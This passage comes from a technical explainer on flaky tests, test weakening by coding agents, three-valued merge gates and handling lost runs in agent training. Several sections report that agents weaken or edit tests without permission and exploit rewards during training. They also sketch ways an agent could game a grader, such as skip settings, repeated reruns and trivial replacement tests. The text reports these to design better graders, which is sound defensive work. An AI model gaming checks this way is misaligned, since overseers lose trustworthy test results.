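| Deleted test has no detected link to the changed code | 4.6% | 7.2% |

The gap is smallest for tests of code that the pull request changes, where a deletion is often unavoidable because the tested function has gone. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that agents deleted tests less often. Among pull requests with test changes, 0.9% of those with agents (3 pull requests) and 4.8% of those by humans (14) deleted tests alongside code changes. These counts are small, and the comparison doesn't allow for differences between projects.

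Deleting fewer tests isn't always better, since obsolete tests may accumulate. In the larger study, pull requests with agents were also less likely to modify existing tests and more likely to add new ones. These new tests could make the suite less reliable if agents' tests are flakier, as the unconfirmed candidates that Jhanglani and colleagues found suggest.

An agent can also keep a test but remove everything that could make it fail. In the larger study, 0.79% of the tests modified with agents lost all their explicit checks, compared with 0.49% of those modified by humans. Yet in a typical project, agents were estimated to do this far less often than humans. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and in some of those, agents removed all the checks much more often than humans did. Some of the tests may have kept their checks in a separate helper function, where they weren't counted.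 The researchers conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

There seems to be no reliable data on how often agents mark tests as skipped compared with people. The earlier comparison includes a category for ignored tests, but the agent figures in that category are identical to those in an unrelated one, probably because of a copying error. Counts of deleted tests don't capture skipped tests, because a test with a skip annotation is still in the file.

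Reviews of real coding sessions have found that agents occasionally weaken tests or other checks without permission. The comparisons with humans could miss some of this behaviour because they rely largely or entirely on merged pull requests, which exclude changes that reviewers rejected because an agent had disabled a test.

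## How are flaky tests found and repaired, and how many runs does that take?

The simplest way to find a flaky test is to run it many times on the same code and see whether it both passes and fails. If a test fails by chance with probability p, and the runs are independent, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that probability has to be 0.05 or less:

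(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that three runs all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 29 | 72.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 97.0% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99.97% |

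Three clean runs are weak evidence that a test is stable. At 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above 63%, and ten clean runs rule out only rates above 26%.

Checking whether a failure is flaky takes far fewer runs. Most flaky tests usually pass, so a flaky failure tends to disappear on the next run. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), which covers 22,352 projects, calculates that a single rerun has a 95% chance of passing for most flaky tests that don't depend on test order. But even if the rerun passes, an intermittent bug in the program may have caused the original failure.

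### How rare are flaky failures?

In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the tests 10,000 times on each of 23 releases of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. This took about 70 years of processor time. They found 62 flaky tests among 27,026. The median flaky test failed in 0.09% of runs, so it would take about 3,300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. Thirteen of the 62 failed more than 10% of the time and would have been easy to find.

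Four of the tests failed only once in 10,000 runs, which leaves their true failure rates uncertain. The rate for such a test could be as low as 0.0018%, and catching a test that fails so rarely would take about 169,000 runs. A clean result can also be misleading. Release 0.45.2 had no observed flaky tests, although the releases just before and after it had 21 and 18.

Kim and colleagues also cite FlakeFlagger, an earlier study that found 811 flaky tests in 24 projects by running each test suite 10,000 times. Ten runs would have found about 26% of them, 100 runs 45% and 1,000 runs 67%.

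The Python study's estimate is much lower, at 170 runs to be 95% sure that a test is not flaky for reasons other than test order. However, the study ran each suite only 200 times in a fixed order, so it mostly found tests that fail fairly often. A test that fails in 0.1% of runs had only an 18% chance of failing in those 200 runs, and tests that never failed did not count towards the estimate.

Few teams can run every test thousands of times after every change. Kim and colleagues suggest a few reruns after each change, more each night, and the most before a release or for tests that have been flaky in the past. They also saved computing time by running the whole suite first and then rerunning only the suspicious tests.

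### Why runs on the same machine can mislead

The formula assumes that runs are independent. Runs on the same machine may share a full disk, a slow network connection or files left in memory by an earlier run, so they tend to fail together.

Suppose a test always fails on one machine in ten and always passes on the others. Its overall failure rate is 10%, so the formula gives 29 runs. The chance of seeing a failure is 95% if each run uses a different randomly chosen machine, but only 10% if all 29 use the same one.

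The Python researchers noticed this problem when every run on one machine failed within a short period. They split their 200 runs into ten batches of 20, with different machines and several hours between batches. If a test's results were the same within each batch but differed between batches, they attributed the flakiness to the infrastructure. They classified 2,158 of the 7,571 flaky tests (28%) this way.

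Clustered failures can also make a test look stable for longer than the formula predicts. A team that relies on a long series of clean runs should spread them over several machines and times of day.

### Making flaky tests fail more often

Testers can create the conditions that cause a rare failure instead of waiting for it to happen. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017) gives an example in which a targeted test raises the failure rate from 1% to 30%, which cuts the number of runs needed for 99% confidence from 458 to 13.

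Shuffling test order exposes tests that depend on one another. In the Python study, 59% of the flaky tests were order-dependent, and about 31 shuffled runs were enough to be 95% sure that a test was not order-dependent. The researchers then ran each of these tests alone. A test that passes alone but fails in some orders is usually the victim of another test that leaves behind changed data. A test that fails alone relies on something that another test sets up. The researchers found 3,168 victims and 738 tests that needed another test to run first.

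Reducing processor time and memory can expose tests that depend on timing. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) found that test suites showed more flaky tests with fewer resources, as long as they had enough memory to finish. Limiting resources may also be cheaper than the usual approach of running other programs to keep the machine busy. For tests of concurrent code, Li and colleagues turned on the Go programming language's race detector, which adds randomness to the order in which parts of a program run.

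Changing the operating system or software versions often exposes flaky tests quickly. In the JavaScript experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, failures that depended on the environment appeared in the first run after the change in 77% of the affected projects. The slowest took ten runs.

Setting the clock can make a rare failure happen every time. One test in the Python study schedules a job to run every five minutes and checks that the next job is at least a second away. The test fails if it runs in the last second before a job is due, which happens about once in 300 runs. Catching the failure by running the test at random times would take about 900 runs, but one run is enough if the tester sets the clock to that second.

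Developers can also reproduce flaky failures by controlling the random seed or the network. Another test in the study shuffles a deck of cards and fails if the same card is still on top. Trying many seeds will eventually produce this failure, and recording the seed lets a developer repeat it. A third test requests a location from an online map service and waits up to ten seconds for the response, so delaying the connection for longer than that should make it fail.

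These methods show that a test can fail, but not how often it fails in normal use. Qiskit's developers told Kim and colleagues that the researchers' first experiment ran more tests at once than the project's own CI does. When the researchers ran fewer tests at once, they found less flakiness.

### Using coverage and test history

Repeated runs are often impractical for system tests and tests that use physical hardware, according to *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023). Researchers have therefore looked for signs of flakiness in information teams already have.

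The tool DeFlaker looks for flaky failures by comparing the latest change with coverage, a record of which lines of code each test executes. If a test used to pass and now fails without having executed any changed code, the failure is probably flaky. This needs no reruns, but it can't determine whether a failure is flaky when the test did execute changed code, which is when a developer most needs to know. It can also mislabel a real failure as flaky if the change affects the program through something the coverage record omits, such as a data file.

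A test's past results can also help show whether it is flaky. Engineers at Apple ranked tests by entropy, which is highest when passes and failures are equally common, and by flip rate, the share of consecutive runs in which the result changes. Flip rate can distinguish tests that have the same entropy. For example, four passes followed by four failures have the same entropy as eight alternating results. But the first series changes at only one of seven points, which suggests that someone introduced a bug halfway through, while the second changes at all seven, which suggests a flaky test. This method doesn't work on a test that an agent has just written, because the test has no history.

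### Can a model recognise a flaky test from its code?

Predicting flakiness from a test's source code would be cheaper still. The usual measures are precision, the share of flagged tests that are flaky, and recall, the share of flaky tests that the detector flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A 2020 flaky-test detector counted words such as "random". Its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, but it did much worse on other projects. SAP tried the same approach and got an F1 of 0.95 on its own benchmark, but the detector failed on production data and the company never deployed it.

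*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* examined newer detectors based on CodeBERT, a language model with 125 million parameters. It found two main reasons for their high scores, besides the use of repaired flaky tests as stable examples:

- In one detector, the software kept using the same model from one round of testing to the next, so the model had already trained on many of the tests it was supposed to judge. Fixing this lowered its F1 on the FlakeFlagger data from 0.79 to 0.64.
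- Researchers had divided tests at random, so tests from the same project appeared in both the training and test data. When the audit kept projects separate, F1 on the same data fell to 0.07. Calling every test flaky would have scored 0.14.

The audit then built its own dataset from 57 projects, using 500 runs to identify stable tests. The table compares the audit's results with those of GPT-OSS-120b, the best-performing model in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026). That study asked language models to judge tests without training them for the task.

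| Detector and test conditions | Recall | F1 | F1 from calling every test flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, 57 projects, tests divided at random | 64% | 0.746 | 0.047 |
| CodeBERT, same data, projects kept separate | 2% | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| CodeBERT, FlakeBench, projects kept separate | 99% | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, IDoFT | 75% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, FlakeBench | 53% | 0.17 | 0.06 |

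The first two rows use the same tests, so the fall from 0.746 to 0.035 comes from separating the projects. A team could still benefit from a detector trained on its own code, but the random split isn't a fair measure of that benefit, because in practice the detector would have to classify tests written after it was trained.

CodeBERT's success on FlakeBench, a set of tests whose stable labels are based on 100 runs, is an exception. It found 261 of 263 flaky tests in unfamiliar projects. According to the audit, this may be because the flaky tests in FlakeBench have causes that people could recognise from the repair, such as relying on the order of an unordered list.

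GPT-OSS-120b had a precision of 91% on IDoFT, a public collection of flaky tests, but 85% of the tests in that version were flaky. On FlakeBench, where only 3% are flaky, its precision was 10%. When Berndt and colleagues gave the models the same questions again, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, up to 25% of the answers differed. These models are no longer current, but a better model would face the same lack of information. Two reviewers who read 50 flaky tests often thought that a skilled developer would not spot the flakiness from the test alone. In one case, the test had to reset a counter, but the code that increased the counter was not part of the test.

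Most test suites contain few flaky tests, which makes it hard for a detector to achieve high precision. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026) estimates that its detector would have a precision of 4.1% in ordinary Swift projects, where 0.4% of tests are flaky, so about 23 of every 24 warnings would be false. The same detector would have a precision of about 91% if half the tests were flaky, as in a balanced evaluation dataset.

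Details of the failed run may be more useful than the test's code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* collected 86 flaky tests that operate a complete web application from more than 450,000 CI runs. A researcher could explain 42% of them from the test code and the CI log, most often as the result of a network problem or an unreliable outside service. Explaining the rest would have required more evidence from the run. The paper proposes agents that suggest a cause and then check it by slowing the network, changing the clock or reordering the tests. This seems a better use of language models than guessing from code, but the paper doesn't test the proposal.

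### Screening tasks for benchmarks and training

Builders of benchmarks and training environments have to find flaky tests in thousands of unfamiliar repositories. For *SWE-rebench*, a collection of 21,336 Python tasks, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used the basic procedure of running the tests that came with each reference patch before and after applying the patch. They required at least one test to fail before the patch and all of the tests to pass afterwards. They recorded the exact version of every library so that later installations would match.

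If a builder makes this comparison only once, a flaky test can look like a test of the bug. A test that fails with probability p, whatever the patch, fails before it and passes after it with probability

p × (1 − p)

A flaky test that fails 10% of the time has a 9% chance of failing one run before the patch and passing one run after it, which would get it labeled fail-to-pass. If it is a task's only fail-to-pass test, even an empty patch will usually be accepted. Requiring three failures before the patch and three passes after it reduces the chance of mislabeling to 0.1³ × 0.9³, or 0.07%.

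Three runs are much worse at finding a test that detects the bug but sometimes fails on correct code. If 50 of 1,000 tasks have a test suite that fails by chance in 10% of runs on the reference patch, three runs per task would remove about 14 of the 50 and leave 36. To have a 95% chance of catching a suite that fails in 1% of runs, a benchmark builder would need 299 runs per task, or 149,500 runs for 500 tasks.

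Meta ran into flaky tests when it built Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks taken from its developers' own requests to a coding assistant. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version ran each test once on the old code. Some tests failed in that run because of timeouts, memory shortages or broken infrastructure, then later passed even with an empty patch, which inflated the agents' scores.

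The newer version first excludes tests known to be flaky and asks a language model whether each remaining test depends on the changed code. The model agreed with human reviewers on 43 of 50 examples. The system then runs each test three times on the old code but counts only the third result, because the first two runs often fail while the environment starts up. Finally, it discards failures whose logs match known infrastructure errors.

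This procedure should remove most start-up failures, but it protects less against ordinary flakiness than you might expect from three runs. A test that fails independently in 10% of runs still has a 10% chance of failing on the third run. The procedure also treats the test as passing on the new code because it passed the last time Meta's system ran it there.

Removing tasks with flaky tests probably leaves a benchmark with fewer bugs involving threads, networks or the clock, because flaky tests are common in code that uses them. Agents could therefore score well on a carefully screened benchmark and still struggle with concurrent or networked software. The remaining tasks also tend to come from projects that are easy to build. SWE-rebench's automatic installation worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories.

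A builder can keep a task and remove only its flaky test, but the grader may then accept patches that the test would have rejected. Repairing the test keeps the task without weakening the grader.

### Matching the repair to the cause

A good repair removes the source of the variation and keeps the check.

| Cause | Usual repair |
|---|---|
| The test doesn't wait for background work | Wait for a signal that the work has finished |
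| Threads run in an unpredictable order | Coordinate them, or fix the program if users could meet the same fault |
| Tests share data | Reset the data or give each test its own copy |
| Results arrive in no fixed order | Sort them, or compare them without regard to order |
| The result depends on the current time | Give the program a fixed time |
| The test uses random numbers | Fix the seed, or draw more samples for a statistical check |
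| The test needs an outside service | Replace the service with a local substitute |
| A time limit is too short | Measure normal running times and set the limit well above them |

In this invented example, an online shop sends a receipt in the background after each purchase:

```python
def test_receipt():
    shop.checkout(order)
    assert mailbox.count() == 1
```

The test fails if it checks the mailbox before the receipt arrives. The repaired version waits for the background job:

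```python
def test_receipt():
    job = shop.checkout(order)
    job.wait(timeout=30)
    assert mailbox.count() == 1
```

The wait ends as soon as the job is done, and the test fails if the job takes longer than 30 seconds. The assertion still requires exactly one receipt.

### Automatic repair at Uber

FlakyGuard, a system Li and colleagues built at Uber, uses a language model to write such repairs. It first runs the flaky test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure. If the test never fails alone, FlakyGuard runs the surrounding group of tests another 1,000 times. It then records which functions call one another during a failed run, and the model follows the calls that seem relevant, since the cause may be several files away from the test. The model then proposes a repair, and FlakyGuard compiles it and repeats the runs. If every run passes, FlakyGuard sends the repair to a developer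 for review.

Over six months, the results were as follows:

| Stage | Tests | Share of previous stage | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlakyGuard attempted a repair | 1,115 | | 100% |
| It reproduced the failure | 798 | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| It produced a repair that passed its checks | 380 | 47.6% | 34.1% |
| Developers accepted the repair | 197 | 51.8% | 17.7% |

Of the accepted repairs, 37% dealt with unpredictable scheduling and 33% with unordered collections. Only 8% dealt with shared data.

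In a separate comparison on 295 reproducible flaky tests, FlakyGuard produced passing repairs for 194. A version of an earlier tool, FlakyDoctor, which shows the model only the test's code, produced them for 134. The experiments used OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may do better. In a survey with 19 responses, every developer found FlakyGuard's explanations of the causes useful.

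Developers rejected some repairs because they were hard to read or did not use the team's own helper functions. They rejected others because they removed assertions or were easy workarounds rather than proper solutions. In other cases, someone had already fixed the test.

FlakyGuard is allowed to change only test code. This limits the damage it can do to the product, but it also means FlakyGuard can't repair a flaky test that fails because of a bug in the program. The best it can do is leave the test alone, and it may instead change the test so that it no longer reveals the bug.

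### Repairs that hide the symptom

FlakyGuard describes a flaky test of UpdateInfo, a function that ran in the background. Given only the test code, the model relaxed the test to accept either one call to the function or none. The test became stable, but it could no longer detect a missing call, which was its purpose.

Adding a fixed delay is another common workaround. If the receipt test waits two seconds before checking the mailbox, it will pass more often, but it will still fail when the server is slower and waste time when the server is faster. A fixed random seed has a less obvious drawback. The test tries the same input on every run, so it may no longer find bugs that other inputs would reveal.

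Some tools deliberately turn failures into skips. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (Dietrich, Rasheed and Tahir, 2022) describes one for Java tests that fail because the network is unavailable. It recognises the network error, marks the test as skipped and records the reason. The tool by Hashemi and colleagues does the same for JavaScript tests that fail only in certain environments. This lets the build continue and is more informative than ignoring the failure, but the test checks nothing on that run. A bug in the program's own network code might also produce an error that looks like an outage.

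### Testing the repair

Rerunning a repaired test can show whether the flakiness is gone, but rarer failures take more runs to rule out. A test that used to fail in 1% of runs needs 299 consecutive passes, because that streak would happen only 5% of the time if the repair had no effect. The runs should also use the conditions that exposed the failure, such as limited processor time or a shuffled test order.

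FlakyGuard's 1,000 runs are enough to expose most failures, but not the rarest. If a test fails in 0.1% of runs, an ineffective repair has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000. FlakyGuard can try up to 18 repairs for each test, so if it had time to try them all and all were ineffective, at least one would almost certainly pass. Such rare failures are hard to reproduce, which should limit the number of these mistakes.

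More reruns can't reveal that a repair has weakened the test, because a test that checks nothing passes every time. The way to find out is to insert a fault into the program on purpose and see whether the test fails. For the receipt test, two suitable faults are a shop that never sends the receipt and one that sends it twice:

| Change to the test | Correct program | Receipt never sent | Receipt sent twice |
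|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the job | Passes | Fails, as it should | Fails, as it should |
| Pause for two seconds | Passes unless the server is slow | Fails, as it should | Fails if both arrive in time |
| Accept zero or one receipt, without waiting | Passes | Passes, so misses the fault | May pass, because the test doesn't wait |
| Skip the test | Doesn't run | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |

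On the correct program, the first and third changes would both pass reruns, and the skip might too if the tool checks only for failures. FlakyGuard's automatic checks only compile the code and rerun the test, so they can't distinguish these changes either. The developers who review its repairs have to notice the difference.

Inserted faults are most useful for comparing the old test with the repaired one. A developer runs both tests against the same faults and looks for any that only the old test catches. Each test needs several runs per fault, because the old test is flaky and may fail by chance on a fault it can't detect. If it fails by chance 20% of the time, a single run per fault would make it appear to catch about one in five of the faults it can't detect, and a sound repair would then seem to have weakened the test.

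## How should a grader or merge gate treat missing and unstable results?

A gate with only two verdicts has to count a missing result as either a pass or a failure. Counting it as a pass can let bad code through, and counting it as a failure blames the code for what may be a broken machine. A third verdict, undetermined, avoids this choice. The gate then combines its required checks like this:

- Reject the change if at least one check ran properly and failed.
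- Accept it if every check ran and passed.
- Otherwise, return undetermined.

A grader or merge gate can reject a change after one valid failure, because passing results from the missing checks would not make the change acceptable. It should accept a change only when it has every result, because any missing check might have failed.

Take a run with ten required checks. Eight pass, one skips, and the machine running the last one crashes. A gate that counts only failures finds none and reports a pass. A gate that calculates the pass rate among finished checks reports 100%. The three-valued gate returns undetermined and shows that only eight of the ten checks ran. What happens next depends on the rerun and on the reason for the skip:

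| Results of the ten checks | Gate that counts only failures | Three-valued gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 passes, 1 skip, 1 machine crash | Pass | Undetermined |
| 9 passes, 1 skip, after a successful rerun | Pass | Undetermined |
| 8 passes, 1 skip, 1 failure, after a failed rerun | Fail | Reject |
| 10 passes, after someone also fixes the cause of the skip | Pass | Accept |
| No check runs | Pass | Undetermined |

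The evidence for adding a third verdict to pass and fail comes from single systems. When Jeon added one to the release gate that had passed without running its checks, the next build failed because of gaps the gate had been accepting. Xu also recommends a third verdict, after finding that almost all skips occurred on broken builds, and notes that studies of medical tests have long reported inconclusive results separately.

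An undetermined verdict should block a merge, but the gate should report that a check is missing, not that the code failed. Otherwise an agent may start editing correct code. If the gate blocks too often, developers may get used to overriding it. With ten checks that each have an independent 1% chance of losing their result, 9.6% of runs will be undetermined. Automatically rerunning each lost check once would cut this to about 0.1%.

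### Tests that both pass and fail

A test that both passes and fails on the same code gives no clear answer either. One way to handle this is to run each test three times, accept on three passes, reject on three failures and return undetermined for a mixture. With independent runs, the results would be:

| | Accept | Undetermined | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, flaky test that fails in 5% of runs | 85.74% | 14.25% | 0.01% |
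| Real fault that shows in 30% of runs | 34.3% | 63.0% | 2.7% |

Requiring three passes would stop the same share of faults, but it would reject 14.26% of correct changes. Here, nearly all of those changes go to a developer or a diagnostic tool instead. This helps only if someone investigates them, for example by running the test many times on the code before the change.

The team has to set the number of runs in advance, or an agent could keep rerunning an undetermined test until it gets the passes it needs.

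### Is the code broken, or the check?

Broken code can also prevent a check from producing a result. A syntax error in the agent's file may stop the framework from loading any tests, and so may a damaged grader file. The two errors can look identical in the log.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use file ownership to distinguish failed work from a broken check. Before the run, the system records which files the agent may write. An unreadable file counts as failed work if it is one of these, and as a broken check if it belongs to the grader. A missing file that the agent was supposed to produce also counts as failed work, so the agent can't escape rejection by deleting it.

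The researchers prove that their rule puts every case into exactly one category without relying on the agent's explanation, but they don't prove that the category matches the true cause. File ownership is also little help when a machine runs out of memory, because either the agent's program or another program on the same machine may have used it all.

### Making sure the required tests ran

The three-valued rule depends on knowing which checks should have run and on keeping the agent from changing them. Five supporting rules help with this, but the evidence for them is uneven:

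| Rule | Error it prevents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed list of required tests | A deleted or renamed test goes unnoticed | Single cases |
| Compare executed tests with the expected number | A suite that stops early counts as complete | Single cases |
| Give each permitted skip a reason and an expiry date | A temporary skip becomes permanent | Reasoning |
| Restore test files before grading | The agent passes by weakening a test | One measurement of several defences together |
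| Review changes to tests and CI settings separately | A change weakens the gate that judges it | Reasoning, and data on missing reviews |

The list should contain test names, not just a total, because the total stays the same if an agent deletes a difficult test and adds a trivial one. The expected count is still useful for catching a suite that crashes after running 12 of its 40 tests. Jeon's repaired gate calculates this count from the check definitions, so it rises automatically when someone adds a check. If an agent can edit those definitions, the gate should read them from a trusted copy. Otherwise, deleting a check would also lower the expected count.

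Checking that expected results exist is safer than searching a log for error messages. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, describes 16 runs that failed after reaching a usage limit but were counted as valid because the software looked for their errors under the wrong file names. The software also searched for "429", the code for too many requests, and matched the harmless number 4294967295. Its list of errors omitted two other usage-limit messages. The study's remedy is to check that every participant on a list fixed in advance has produced output.

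Allowing some expected tests to be missing may be acceptable when building environments, but it is too loose for a final verdict. The pipeline in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* accepts an environment only if the framework finds more than 90% of the expected tests and the results repeat. With 1,000 expected tests, up to 99 could be missing, possibly including the only one that checks the bug.

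There will sometimes be good reasons to skip a required test. A permit might allow test_excel_export to skip on Windows until 31 March 2027 because a library doesn't support Windows yet, and name the team responsible. While the permit is valid, the gate can accept a change without that result. If the test skips on Linux, or after the expiry date, the verdict is undetermined. The permit has an expiry date because developers often leave tests disabled long after fixing the original problem. A general allowance of five skips per run, for example, would be weaker because it would cover any five tests.

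Teams should also test the gate itself. Jeon recommends including a case in which no check produces a result, because teams can't tell from a successful run whether the gate would also accept an empty one.

### Keeping the agent away from the tests

Before grading, the grader can apply the agent's changes, except those to test files, to a clean copy of the repository and add the trusted tests. *LEGO-RL* hides the tests until grading and reverts the agent's edits to test files. Before adding its defences, *LEGO-RL* recorded such edits at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%. Some of these edits may have been honest attempts to update or add tests.

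The trusted copy should include the files that control the tests, such as pytest's configuration. Otherwise, an agent could leave every test intact and add a setting that skips them. Even with those files included, the agent's code may be able to interfere with the tests because it usually runs in the same process.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which strengthening the graders for agent tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. That result reflects all the changes to the graders together, so it doesn't show how much restoring test files alone would achieve.

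Restoring old tests can also cause a grader to reject good work. If the task is to rename a function, a test that uses the old name will fail. In everyday development, a team can run both the old tests and the pull request's new ones, and ask a reviewer to resolve any conflict. The CI settings that determine whether a pull request passes should also come from the main branch, so that the pull request can't change them.

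Changes to tests and CI settings also need a separate review, in which someone checks whether they weaken the gate. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined merged pull requests from June and July 2025. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the program and its infrastructure, which includes CI settings, containers and deployment files. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of these merged without external review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. Among contributors without write access to the repository, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people.

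The researchers recommend access rules based on file paths, which can require particular people to approve changes to certain files. They measured how often review is missing, but not how many weakened checks such a rule would catch.

### What to do with a lost training attempt

When the machine fails during training, the developers have to decide whether to score the attempt as zero, retry it or discard it.

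Scoring it as zero turns a random machine failure into a false rejection whenever the code was correct. Discarding the attempt avoids this, but it biases the data if wrong code crashes more often. Let p be the share of correct attempts, c the crash rate of correct attempts and w the crash rate of wrong ones. After discarding the crashes, the share of correct attempts is

p × (1 − c) / [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × (1 − w)]

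If correct and wrong attempts crash at the same rate, discarding crashes doesn't change the expected success rate. But if crashes affect 2% of 400 correct attempts and 20% of 600 wrong ones, discarding them leaves 392 correct attempts and 480 wrong ones, so the success rate appears to be 45% instead of 40%. Scoring crashes as zero would give 39.2%, which is much closer.

Discarding attempts also affects what the agent learns. For example, two of eight attempts in a group might be correct, two might run but give wrong answers, and four might crash because of the agent's own mistakes. If the crashes score zero, each crash gets an advantage of −0.58. If the developers discard them, only the two wrong attempts that ran get a negative advantage (−1), and nothing discourages the agent from crashing. This could make crashes more common.

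Wrong code may well crash more often than correct code. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents in training often try to exploit the reward or accidentally crash the environment. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents may also corrupt files or use up resources that other attempts need. One machine in DSec can host 3,200 containers. A unit of about 160 machines creates about 3 million isolated environments a day, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 3,000 failures to explain each day.

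Retrying is the best option if the failure happened during grading, because the grader can test the same patch again on another machine. If the agent crashed while working, a new attempt will usually produce different code. Repeating the task until an attempt finishes has the same bias as discarding the crashes, because only attempts that didn't crash remain.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a team that changed its rules after such failures. In its first run, the team counted 30 attempts as failures even though they had lost their connection to the model. The team now reruns attempts affected by infrastructure faults. If the robot's vision service loses its connection, the team treats the attempt as inconclusive, even if the robot succeeded. Discarding only the failed attempts would inflate the success rate. If 100 attempts hit an outage and 30 succeeded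 anyway, the record would gain 30 successes and no failures.

### How current training systems handle failures

Several training systems try to separate machine failures from agents' mistakes:

| System | Leaves out of training | Still scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | Failures that the server attributes to itself | Endless loops and memory shortages that the agent caused |
| *LEGO-RL* | Failed environment set-ups and attempts that exceed the time limit | Attempts that reach the limit on turns or tokens |
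| *SWE-Master* | Container failures | Attempts that run out of time or turns, using the code as it stands |

Other systems are stricter. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives a reward of zero unless the agent successfully submits a patch. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) subtracts 0.2 for endings such as a timeout, reaching the step limit or giving no answer.

Timeouts are hard to classify because either a slow machine or an endless loop in the agent's code can cause one. LEGO-RL left out 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts, depending on the software around the model. Claude Code had the highest rate, and most of its excluded attempts were timeouts, so some of the agent's own mistakes may have gone unpenalized. Gupta and Joshi cite mixed evidence on the related question of whether to train on answers that reach the length limit. Leaving them out helped when the limit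 was short but not when it was long.

The server in *Explore More, Drift Less* tries to identify whether the agent or the server caused each failure. If it misclassifies an agent failure as a server failure, the attempt is discarded from training and the results look too good. The developers did not record how many attempts they discarded. They also did not repeat the training with every discarded attempt scored as a failure, which would have shown how large the bias could be.

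Developers should discard an attempt ruined by a machine failure before calculating the group's average reward. Suppose seven attempts succeed and a machine failure ruins the eighth. If developers score the eighth as zero and remove it only after calculating the average, the other seven each keep an advantage of +0.38. Removing it first gives all seven an advantage of zero, which is correct because their rewards are equal.

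LEGO-RL gives direct evidence that scoring lost runs as zero distorts comparisons. In an experiment with four training sets, the developers scored lost validation runs as zero. Excluding those runs changed the solve rates by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Before training, all four groups used the same model, but their scores differed by up to 2.4 points, and excluding the lost runs reduced the gap to 0.8. In another run, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because of a problem with task setup, not a worse agent. Only 60 of the 172 attempts had reached grading.

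Repairing the infrastructure prevents many missing and unstable results. KAT-Coder's developers reduced disk use, which cut the share of attempts lost to timeouts from 6–7% to under 1%. They also fixed environment variables that had corrupted 6–7% of test verdicts. The rate of wrong feedback from the sandbox fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as frequent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

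*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of language model behaviour, shows how to check whether lost runs are likely to bias a result. About 6% of its samples failed. More than 95% of the error messages pointed to outside infrastructure, and the failures came in short bursts that affected all new runs. The researchers concluded that most of the failed runs had stopped before the model wrote anything, so its behaviour could not have caused those failures.

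For coding agents, it would be sensible to regrade the same patch on another machine, up to a fixed number of times, and to run the reference patch there too. If the reference patch finishes but the agent's patch keeps crashing, the agent's code is probably responsible and should score zero. If both crash, the developers can discard the attempt and record why. This procedure rests on reasoning, because Explore More, Drift Less lacks the kind of comparison that would test it.

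### Checking the grader

A grader should consistently accept the reference patch and reject an empty one. Ding and colleagues tested this by running each patch three times on 120 SWE-bench Pro tasks with the network off, and 113 tasks passed. The tests ran out of memory on four others. Two reference patches failed even in the normal setup, and one failed only because it needed the network.

The number of allowed retries also matters. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed reference patch up to ten times. A patch that fails in 80% of runs has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten, so a very unreliable task could get through. Its tests would then wrongly reject most correct solutions during training. Ding and colleagues suggest setting the number of runs in advance and removing unstable tasks before the main experiment.

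The grader should also accept other solutions that are known to be correct. The cases of missing libraries show that a grader can accept every reference patch and still reject patches that need other libraries. Patches the benchmark has already accepted are an easy source of alternatives because nobody has to label them again. But some may contain bugs the tests missed, so a person should check a sample.

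Checking for false acceptances requires patches known to be wrong, and an empty patch is the easiest of these to reject. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged correct work in 209 ways, and their repaired checks caught every one, which suggests a false acceptance rate of at most 1.8%. When they then stopped changing the checks and introduced new kinds of damage, the checks accepted 23.3% of the new examples. The earlier result was too optimistic because they had used the same kinds of damage to find and repair weaknesses in the checks. A team should therefore set aside some wrong patches and use them only for the final check.

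All these patches should run again whenever the container, libraries, parser or test list changes, and on more than one machine. In the Darwin Gödel Machine replay, seven patches got different verdicts on different machines. Regular runs are useful even if nobody has changed anything, because an outside service can change.

### What to publish

Readers can judge a score much better if the grader's developers publish five figures with it:

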